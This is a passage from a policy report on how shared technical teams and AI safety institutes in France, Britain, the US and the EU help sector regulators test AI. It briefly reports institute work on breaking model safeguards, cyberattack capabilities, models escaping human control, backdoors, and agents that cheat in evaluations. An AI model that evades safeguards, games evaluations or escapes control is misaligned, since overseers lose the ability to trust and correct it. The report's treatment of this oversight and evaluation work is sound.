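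Tools that one authority commissions can serve others, so PEReN tries to make its software compatible with all its partners' systems. The European Commission chose a similar model for its technical centre, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. Reusing tools is a better argument for sharing a team than the team's size. If Arcom and the competition authority each hired five engineers, both groups might spend months writing a program to collect the same data from the same app.

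The main technical drawback of a central team is its limited knowledge of each sector. A team that is expert in recommendation algorithms may have no idea which errors in a lift are dangerous. PEReN's strongest work is in its original field, where it has dealt with the same platforms and many of the same officials for years. Under the AI Act it would also have to advise on toys, boats and credit scores. It could pair its engineers with a regulator's inspectors, but the regulator would then have to supply an inspector who has time to explain the field and can tell when technically impressive work answers the wrong question.

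A shared team works best for regulators that already have some technical capacity. CNIL has its own AI specialists, as the Sénat's rapporteur pointed out, so it can give PEReN a precise request and check the results. A regulator without such staff needs more help but is less able to ask for it. Lending it an engineer for several months would probably help more than handling its requests remotely.

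Regulators also have to compete for the team's time. A medicines agency worried about missed diagnoses may have to wait behind a broadcasting regulator that needs an analysis before an election. PEReN also has an agreement to help the European Commission enforce its rules for large platforms, and called that work a priority for 2024. This may help French regulators indirectly, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms, but it leaves the engineers less time for other work.

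Ministerial control is the hardest problem to solve in this model. CNIL and Arcom must by law be independent of the ministers who approve PEReN's programme, yet those ministers can influence what the authorities are able to investigate by deciding which projects PEReN's engineers do first. The DGE, which pays the engineers, also promotes French business and innovation. It took part in negotiations on the AI Act with PEReN's technical help, and it would help to coordinate the Act's enforcement.

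There is no public sign that ministers have used this position to block an investigation, and every authority that could join PEReN chose to. The risk of obstruction is greatest when the government is under scrutiny. If the Défenseur des droits suspected that a ministry's algorithm discriminated against people who claim benefits, PEReN would be the obvious team to examine it, but PEReN answers to other ministers in the same government. A refusal might also be hard to recognise, because a busy team always has a legitimate reason to postpone a project.

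A separate budget would reduce PEReN's dependence on the DGE, but ministers would still approve its programme. Reserving working days for each independent authority would help more, since the authority could use them on any case within its remit without asking a minister. Reserving days would make the team somewhat less flexible, and if fifteen authorities shared 25 engineers equally, each would have the equivalent of fewer than two full-time staff, even with no other customers.

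## What do AI safety and security institutes give sector regulators?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much of what PEReN lacks. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. But Britain and the United States set up their institutes to tell ministers and security agencies what the most powerful AI models can do, and sector regulators have mostly had to learn from them indirectly.

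### How AISI gets and tests a model

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. By March 2026 it had agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

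Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview by the AI Security Institute (AISI) show what this access is worth. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but at first let only about 50 companies use it, according to The Decoder, so a bank supervisor could not have bought access and tried it. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, in which it had to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed both of AISI's ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

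AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities grow, using the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If models can complete one-hour tasks now, in a year they would complete almost three-hour tasks at the first rate and almost six-hour tasks at the second. The newest models have improved faster than both estimates, though AISI does not know whether that is a new trend or a single jump. A regulator that takes a year to write cybersecurity guidance could therefore describe much weaker attackers than its firms will face.

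The AI Security Institute's other subjects include chemical and biological weapons, ways around a model's safeguards, models that escape human control, and AI's influence on people's opinions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the areas the institute tests as "critical to national security and public safety".

In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs and peers that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled, and reported seeing no reason to change AISI's legal status to improve it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Seven months later, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17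 days. AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Outside evaluators often get less than a week with a model before its release, so a 17-day gap could last longer than the whole testing period. A British regulator that relied on AISI for evidence would therefore depend on decisions by the US government as well as by the developers.

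### CAISSI and the TRAINS taskforce

The American centre, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. It made its first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it renegotiated them and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow it to test in classified settings.

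NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which do not include helping American regulators. The centre's evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it looks for hidden backdoors in the AI of rival countries. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The list does include a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

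The centre brings in expertise from the rest of government through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members help develop tests, take part in them and comment on the results. The founding members in November 2024, besides the centre itself, were:

- the Defense Department, with its chief digital and AI office and the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
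- the Homeland Security department, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, which carry out and pay for medical research.

None of these is a sector regulator in the ordinary sense, but the National Institutes of Health share a parent department with the FDA, and Homeland Security contains the agency that regulates airport security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* mentions neither regulator. TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but NIST's announcement does not name the newer ones, so a regulator may have joined.

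It would be joining a centre with a small budget and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the Volpe Center's rates, that would buy about 27 analysts for a year, with nothing left for computing. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the head of NIST was still acting director in November.

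The centre has also stopped publishing its reports, apparently in the summer of 2026. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and the assessment was still on its website in late November. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Published results are the easiest for regulators to use. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could cite NIST's face recognition tests against IntelliVision because NIST had published them under the company's name. The centre's 40-plus evaluations of general-purpose models would be very useful to American regulators, but most of the results are unavailable to them.

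Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would help a sector regulator only if the centre's staff had time for the regulator's questions. A manufacturer's lawyers could also challenge the centre's findings in court on the grounds that it reports to politicians.

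The Associated Press compares CAISI with NHTSA, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. NHTSA can do this because it has legal powers over carmakers as well as a test programme, while CAISI has only the test programme. No American sector regulator seems to have relied on a CAISI evaluation in a public decision.

### What reaches British regulators

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI "often speaks to representatives in Ofcom", so that Ofcom can act on risks earlier. According to Narayan, most British regulators check legal compliance after a product comes out, while AISI studies models beforehand. In principle, this division of work is sensible. For example, AISI might find that a new model readily gives instructions for self-harm once a user gets past its safeguards, and Ofcom could then question the companies that plan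 to build the model into their services.

It is unclear whether anything like that has happened. Narayan described conversations but did not mention a test that Ofcom requested or a decision that followed from one. Ofcom also had limited powers to act on such a warning, because in February 2026 the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the web. The government was seeking powers to close that gap.

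AISI shares its findings more regularly with others than with sector regulators. When it finds a weakness in a model, it tells the developer, which can fix it before release. Narayan said in a March 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the findings are used in work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. techUK (2025), a trade association, included regulators among those with whom AISI shares findings, but gave no example.

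AISI also advises the prime minister directly. In November 2026 its two directors set out their concerns in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A prime minister can act on this by seeking an international agreement, as Burnham did, but the medicines regulator would have trouble turning it into a question about a particular device.

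There seems to be no published evaluation by AISI with the MHRA or the ICO. AISI has done more on child safety. In 2025 it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images, and Narayan named child safety as an area where AISI's work helps the rest of government. But the Home Office is a ministry rather than a regulator, and the main users of this work are likely to be police and lawmakers.

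### The warning to banks in May 2026

British financial authorities are the regulators most likely to have used AISI's results. On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on the FCA website about advanced AI and cyberattacks. They said that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were faster, cheaper and able to work on a larger scale. They told firms to fix weaknesses in their systems more quickly, make sure their boards understand the risks, and check the software and services they buy.

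The three authorities did not cite a test for this judgement. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) linked the warning to British testing of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that was MLex's own summary. AISI had published its latest Mythos results two days before the warning. Three public bodies would struggle to agree a statement in that time, so if the judgement relies on AISI's work, it probably relies mainly on the April results or a private briefing.

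AISI's work could also have informed the May statement through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. AISI and the NCSC had written advice for defenders together in April, and the May statement refers firms to the NCSC for guidance. Like AISI, the statement emphasises basic measures such as controlling who has access to a system, although almost any cybersecurity expert would recommend these.

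However, the statement goes further than AISI's published results. A model that completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts is dangerous, but a bank cannot tell from that score whether a skilled person would have done better. The authorities may also have drawn on the NCSC's own knowledge or on Anthropic's account of the model. AISI's tests probably influenced the warning, but the public record does not prove it.

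Even with proof, the warning would fall short of the last stage on the four-stage scale, because it restated existing rules instead of changing them. The authorities wrote that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The warning still shows how a security test can help a regulator. Supervisors already require banks to withstand cyberattacks, and AISI is well equipped to assess how capable AI models are at such attacks.

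The AI Security Institute can also tell supervisors roughly how long it will take for criminals to be able to download models that match the leading closed ones. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, criminals could have a downloadable equivalent of April's Mythos between August and November 2026. Mythos was unusually strong, so it may take longer to match, but a supervisor could reasonably use the estimate to set a deadline for banks to repair old systems.

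The authorities have continued to work through the NCSC. In July the Bank of England started a forum where large banks share what they learn from using advanced AI to defend themselves. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) lists the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the NCSC as the other public bodies taking part, but does not list AISI. An intermediary may suit the banks, since the NCSC knows their networks and can turn a test score into practical advice. Most other regulators have no equivalent. The equality commission, for example, has no intermediary to work out what an AISI finding about a model means for discrimination law.

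Regulators that oversee the cybersecurity of essential services may be the next to benefit. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would tighten the rules for healthcare, energy, water and transport. In October 2026 the government said only that it would consider using those rules to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. AISI and the NCSC are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If companies have to report such incidents, a water or energy regulator will need someone to explain what the agent did, and AISI would be an obvious choice.

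### Institutes with a duty to help regulators

France has given its institute, INESIA, an explicit duty to support regulation. INESIA also evaluates the reliability and performance of models and works on making advanced models secure. Its members include PEReN, LNE, ANSSI and Inria, the national research institute for computer science. The state's defence and security secretariat leads INESIA together with the DGE, which also pays PEReN's staff.

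Together, the members could handle most of the X-ray test described at the start of this report. PEReN could help the medicines agency frame the question, LNE could design the test and collect the images, ANSSI could check whether an attacker can tamper with the system, and Inria could work on any unsolved problems. The agency would still have to provide clinicians.

INESIA's value depends on whether its four members cooperate better than before, because France did not build it a separate laboratory and regulators could already approach PEReN or buy a test from LNE. There is no clear public example of an INESIA evaluation that a sector regulator requested or used. The members are all operating, but INESIA's help for regulators has not clearly moved beyond "announced".

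Australia chose a similar purpose for its AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 with about A$30 million and a planned start in early 2026. The government said the institute would monitor and test advanced AI, and its findings would help ministers and regulators keep laws and safety measures up to date. This is closer to what a sector regulator needs than CAISSI's list of duties, because the government named regulators among those the institute is meant to serve. But the institute could fulfil that purpose through quarterly briefings alone, and no product test it has carried out for a regulator seems to be public.

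Britain has considered giving AISI binding regulatory functions and decided against it. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would do so, the minister gave the government's usual answer that existing regulators should oversee most AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This makes AISI's support more important, because those regulators often cannot test AI themselves.

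### Why security tests miss most regulators' questions

AISI and CAISI ask what a model could do if a determined attacker used it or if it escaped its owner's control. They therefore try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, often with its safeguards weakened. A sector regulator, by contrast, usually asks how a finished product affects ordinary people in everyday use. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's work as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

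The table gives some questions that British regulators might ask about AI.

| Regulator's question | Closest work by AISI | What the regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England: could criminals use a new model to break into a bank? | Cyber tests | Knowledge of how well each bank defends its own network |
| Ofcom: can a child get a chatbot to describe methods of self-harm? | Tests of how easily users get past safeguards | Tests of the actual service, with the kind of conversations children have |
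| Financial Conduct Authority: does a bank's assistant talk customers into unsuitable loans? | Research on persuasion | The bank's instructions to the model, and sales records |
| MHRA: does the X-ray system miss collapsed lungs? | Little | Images, radiologists and access to the installed product |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission: does a lender's software turn down too many black applicants? | Little | Applications, decisions and data on applicants' ethnicity |

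The institutes' work fits regulators' needs less well further down the table, because the outcome depends less on a general-purpose model. In the bank example, the danger comes from the model itself. In the lending example, the system may not contain a general-purpose model at all, and the bias could come from the lender's old records.

AISI's work on persuasion is the best evidence that an institute can study ordinary users. It ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This matters to a financial regulator because a company that tunes an assistant to sell more might unintentionally make it less truthful. The regulator would still have to show that this had happened at a particular company.

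Tests of safeguards are relevant to several regulators too. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested for its December 2025 report. Ofcom could use this result to reject a company's claim that its chatbot never produces harmful content. But the result doesn't measure how often children see such content, because AISI's experts work much harder to defeat safeguards than a child would.

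### Can regulators reuse the institutes' tools?

Supporters can reply that the institutes' methods and software are useful even when their results are not. Their best example is Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. It was released as open source in 2024, so anyone can use and change it for free. DSIT's annual report calls it an international reference point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

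An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The first is a dataset of questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The second is a procedure for giving each task to the model, possibly with tools such as a web browser. The third is a scorer, which compares the model's output with the right answer or uses another model to grade it. Inspect runs every task, calculates the scores and logs the inputs and outputs.

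Suppose the equality commission wanted to test an AI assistant that recommends whether a lender should approve a loan. It could write 500 realistic applications and make two copies of each, identical except for a name that suggests a different ethnic background. Inspect would submit all 1,000 and record the recommendations. If the assistant recommended approving 300 of the applications under one set of names and 260 under the other, the commission would have a strong reason to investigate and a log that the lender could check. An experienced engineer could set this up in days, and most of the code would also work for testing a recruitment tool.

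The commission would need more than software to test the assistant properly. Changing only the name would not reveal bias that works through postcodes or gaps in employment. The commission would need people who understand lending to write believable applications, and lawyers to decide how large a difference breaks the law. The lender would also have to give the commission a way to connect to the assistant. An X-ray system installed in a hospital may have no such connection, in which case an engineer would have to build one or a technician would have to feed in the images by hand.

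Some British regulators already work in a similar way. SecurityBrief UK reports that several have built simple evaluation frameworks for the AI tools their own staff use. They score a tool's answers against reference answers for accuracy and other qualities, and set a pass mark. A regulator that can do this for its own document-search tool has many of the skills it would need to test a company's chatbot. It is unclear whether any of them use Inspect, and a small regulator might find a spreadsheet easier.

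More specialised tools will matter as companies start to sell AI agents. AISI says Transect, the open-source software it released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a test and decide which parts to examine closely. An agent that handles insurance claims might take hundreds of steps per claim, and nobody at an insurance regulator could read them all. CAISSI has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, another problem a regulator would otherwise discover through its own mistakes.

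The reply is therefore right about a good part of the engineering, because open tools save a regulator from building its own software and make results easier for others to repeat. But they do little to help a regulator get suitable data, sector experts and access to products, which was the hardest part of the X-ray test. Free software also needs staff to run it, and the regulators that most need help have the fewest people able to do that.

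### Could the institutes do more for regulators?

An institute could arrange for another organisation to run tests on a regulator's subject. CAISSI has tried this with the company Scale AI on a security subject. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, they developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale has tested about 30 models on it. The models were right about half the time, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private, as NIST does with its photographs.

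The government chose chemistry because it is important to national security. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could easily build such tests in any other field the government cares about. "Easily" deserves some doubt, because Scale sells evaluations and DualChem took 20 months from the partnership's announcement to publication. Still, the FDA could supply the medical knowledge, and CAISSI the method, for a similar test of AI that gives health advice.

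Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI support Britain's private testing companies. AISI would help define what a trustworthy evaluation requires, and UKAS, the national accreditation service, would certify companies that meet the standard. The proposal is aimed mainly at industry and government buyers, but regulators could benefit too. The ICO, for example, is gaining the power to make companies pay for technical reports, and it would have a list of competent testers to choose from. This role would take AISI beyond its present remit as a security research body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

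Lending staff to regulators would be simpler. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it arranged in 2024 to exchange staff with Canada's institute, but there is no sign of a similar scheme with British regulators. Two AISI engineers who spent six months at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency could teach its staff to run tests, and would return knowing which medical questions they could answer by testing a model.

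The main obstacle to closer work is that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. A developer shares an unreleased model because it expects help with security. If AISI passed a finding to the ICO and the ICO then fined the developer, other companies might stop cooperating, and Britain would lose early access to the most dangerous models. Many sector regulators can demand information by law but, unlike AISI, lack the staff to examine it.

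AISI's engineers could avoid part of this problem by working only on material that a regulator has obtained with its own powers. If Ofcom demanded access to a chatbot, borrowed AISI staff could help test the finished service without using anything the developer had shared with AISI in confidence. Developers might still object to the same people running both regulatory and voluntary tests, so those engineers would probably have to stay off voluntary tests of that company's models for a while. With a little over 100 technical staff, AISI could spare engineers for a few important cases a year.

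## How does the European Union pool testing for national authorities?

The European Union's 27 countries share the enforcement of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. National market surveillance authorities check whether most of these systems comply. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* attributes that number to inspectorates that already check products such as lifts and toys and will also have to check the AI inside them. These inspectorates include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira.

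Few of these bodies will ever employ an AI engineer. The Act therefore requires governments to give their authorities enough resources, and sets up shared testing structures and a panel of experts to support them.

### What each country must provide

Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Some of the staff must have a thorough understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. The Act sets no minimum budget or headcount, so a government can call almost any level of resources adequate.

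Every two years, governments must report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on whether their authorities have enough money and people. The first reports were due in August 2025. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent governments a list of what to submit. The reports don't seem to be public, so there is no reliable count of how many countries have staffed their authorities.

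EU countries had to name their national authorities under the AI Act by August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list showed a national contact point for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Three of those eight, including Spain's, still awaited a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found more progress by 17 June, when nine countries had named both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve certification bodies. Another 12 had named some of these authorities or had a proposal to do so, and six had named none.

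Germany has since passed its law. Denmark's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but a year later the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor. The 2025 law may cover only the parts of the Act that applied first.

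These delays helped to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, gives late national authorities and late technical standards as reasons for the postponement. The requirements for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, an authority that wants to act against the X-ray system from the earlier example will have to rely on medical-device law.

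Authorities already have some AI to test, however, because since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To check a generator's safeguards, testers have to try to get past them, record how often that works and compare the result with what other developers have achieved. An inspectorate that normally checks toys would struggle to do this alone.

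### The testing structures that Article 84 promises

Article 84 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which do for AI what the EU's existing testing facilities do for ordinary products. Those facilities test products when an authority or the Commission asks, and develop new test methods. Under the European Commission's *Article 84*, the AI structures must also give independent technical or scientific advice to authorities that request it. The Act's preamble describes their purpose as reinforcing the capacities of the member states, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*.

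If a structure existed, the toy inspectorate could send it the name of the image generator and ask whether the safeguards work. The structure's engineers could run the same set of attempts on competing generators and keep the set for the next authority with the same question. Having 27 countries each develop their own test would be wasteful, particularly since the generator is probably the same in all of them.

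Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. But it sets no deadline or budget, and the Commission does not seem to have designated a structure, so the arrangement has only been "announced".

The Commission has spent money on testing general-purpose models, which it supervises through its AI Office. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as chemical weapons and loss of human control. This will help the AI Office question the largest developers, but it will do little for a national inspectorate that needs to test a toy it has doubts about.

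The AI Office also handles some cases in place of national authorities. Since the amendments, it alone supervises most AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices and other regulated products, along with many systems that banks provide. An authority that suspects a popular chatbot of breaking the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office then has up to four months to decide whether to act.

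That decision will depend on a small team. The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The amending law requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

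### The panel of independent experts

Authorities can already ask for help from the scientific panel, a group of 60 outside specialists. Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* gives the legal basis. Members must have expertise in AI and be independent of AI companies, and they publish declarations of their interests. According to the European Commission, they serve renewable two-year terms and most work at universities.

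The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Suppose a German authority wanted advice on how to test the X-ray system under the high-risk rules:

1. It would send the AI Office a request that states its purpose and explains why the panel's help is necessary and proportionate.
2. The AI Office would weigh the request against the panel's capacity and other countries' need for access. It has two weeks to decide, but the two weeks start only once it has all the information it wants.
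3. If the AI Office agreed, the Commission would appoint one lead expert and two contributors, after checking for conflicts of interest. If it refused, it would have to give reasons.
4. The experts would do the work on a timetable set by the panel's own rules of procedure.

Germany might have to pay for the experts' time. The original Act left these fees to a later Commission regulation, but that regulation did not set them. The amended Article 69 allows the same rate that the Commission pays for its own requests. The Commission has long paid many outside experts €450 a day. If that rate applied here, three experts working for ten days each would cost €13,500, so the fee is unlikely to deter a national government.

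Capacity is a bigger constraint. If 1% of the roughly 2,000 authorities asked for help at once, their 20 requests would occupy all 60 experts. The experts also have other jobs and advise the AI Office on general-purpose models.

The panel's expertise fits that second task better. Its listed fields include dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on models that escape human control and on AI that improves itself. Some members surely also know about medical AI or discrimination, and the rules let the Commission choose experts with sector knowledge. But a device authority may find, as British regulators do with AISI, that the best experts available have worked mainly on a different problem.

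The panel also has no laboratory. It can tell an authority which test to run and whether a manufacturer's figures are convincing, but somebody else has to collect the images and run the software. The Act's drafters seem to have expected this, since Article 69, in the version published by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to organise the experts and the testing structures so that they work well together. So far the Commission has the experts but not the testing structures.

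The panel is operating, but no member state seems to have publicly called on it. The panel must publish its opinions, except where they would reveal confidential information, so a request about a named company's product might never become public. It is also early, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

### Testing facilities built for developers

The EU built its large AI testing facilities mainly to help companies. In 2023 the Commission and national governments launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, each a network of laboratories, universities and real-world sites in several countries. Their combined budget is about €220 million over five years, roughly half of it from the EU.

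| Facility | Budget | Lead organisation | What a company can test there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | €60 million | Charité, a Berlin university hospital | Diagnostic software and care robots, in laboratories and hospitals |
| agrifoodTEF | €60 million | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute | Weeding robots and crop monitoring, on farms |
| AI-MATTERS | €60 million | CEA, a French public research body | Factory robots and automated quality checks |
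| Citcom.ai | €40 million | Technical University of Denmark | Systems for traffic, energy and other city services |

A typical customer is a small company with a working prototype. A start-up with a weeding robot, for example, could try it on several soils, get an independent measurement of how many crops it destroys, and get help preparing for certification. Public funding lets the facilities charge small companies less than the full cost. France's LNE is one of the participating laboratories.

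These facilities have much of what an authority lacks. TEF-Health includes hospitals, so it could probably assemble chest X-rays and radiologists faster than a device regulator could. The four facilities' budgets total about €44 million a year. The EU seems to have no comparable budget for national authorities' tests.

The Act gives the facilities only a supporting role. Its preamble mentions technical help for AI providers and the bodies that certify products. The facilities can also support regulatory sandboxes like the ICO's. Each country must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. An authority could learn a lot from watching a facility test a product in a sandbox, but companies choose whether to take part. There seems to be no public example of an authority ordering a test from one of the four facilities for an investigation.

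If authorities did start ordering tests, the facilities would have a conflict of interest. Suppose TEF-Health helped the manufacturer of the X-ray system improve its software and prepare its safety file, and two years later a regulator asked TEF-Health to test whether the same software misses collapsed lungs. A bad result would cast doubt on TEF-Health's earlier work, and other manufacturers might hesitate to bring it their unfinished products. The regulator would also need to check whether the manufacturer had already seen the test images.

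EU product law avoids conflicts of interest in testing ordinary goods by allowing its official testing facilities to work only for public bodies. Article 84 of the AI Act borrows the list of those facilities' tasks but does not mention the rule about customers, so it is unclear whether the Commission could designate a laboratory that also sells tests to AI companies. Banning all such laboratories would exclude many of the most experienced people. A reasonable compromise would be to send each case to a laboratory that has never worked for the manufacturer, which is possible because each facility has members in several countries. The laboratories would have to disclose their customers to the authority and could not use its test images in commercial work.

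The facilities' original five-year funding runs out around the end of 2027, just as the first high-risk requirements start to apply. Unless governments extend it, the facilities may have to rely more on paying customers when authorities begin to need their testing.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission already runs a technical centre that helps it enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Its staff include data scientists and social scientists. Under the Act, the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

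Platforms of this size must assess and reduce the risks that their services create, for example to children. ECAT's staff read these assessments and look for claims they can check. They might set up test accounts that imitate 13-year-old users and record which videos a platform recommends to them over several weeks. They can also advise the Commission's lawyers on which internal data to demand, join inspections, and check whether the platform's explanation matches its data. The Commission's staff decide whether the platform has broken the law.

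Large platforms must keep a searchable library of the advertisements they show, which researchers use to find scams and hidden political campaigns. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over its library. The Commission said it tested TikTok's tools as part of the investigation, and in May 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the library gave too little information about the content of advertisements, who paid for them and whom they targeted, and that people could not search it properly.

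That December the Commission closed this part of the case by making TikTok's promises legally binding. TikTok agreed to show advertisements as users see them, update the library within 24 hours and add more ways to search it. Technical tests had therefore contributed to a regulatory decision, the last of the four stages. The Commission did not publish the tests or say exactly what ECAT did, but ECAT probably had a substantial part in them because it exists to do this kind of work. However, the tests concerned a search tool, and checking whether a library shows who paid for an advertisement is much simpler than measuring how an AI system affects its users.

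ECAT's position makes its work easier for the Commission to use. ECAT is part of the Commission, so the Commission can change the question halfway through an investigation without negotiating a new contract. The Commission also has legal powers to get data from platforms. ECAT has only a few dozen platforms to learn about, and it does not sell them advice.

A similar centre for the AI Act would have a harder job because it would serve authorities in 27 countries, which work in different languages and oversee products ranging from lifts to exam software. These authorities would also compete for its engineers' time, as French regulators do for PEReN's. The Joint Research Centre would still be an obvious candidate to host a testing structure. It already helps run the scientific panel's secretariat, and product law allows the Commission to designate its own laboratories as testing facilities.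 It could start with questions that many authorities share, such as whether image generators' safeguards work, and leave systems that analyse X-rays to laboratories with access to patients.

### Who does the testing in Spain and Germany

Spain created a specialised AI agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in 2023. According to CMS, a draft law would have AESIA enforce most of the AI Act's bans, its transparency rules, and its rules for high-risk uses in five areas, including education and employment. Other authorities would keep responsibility for their own sectors. The law was still a draft in June 2026, so AESIA did not yet have its full powers.

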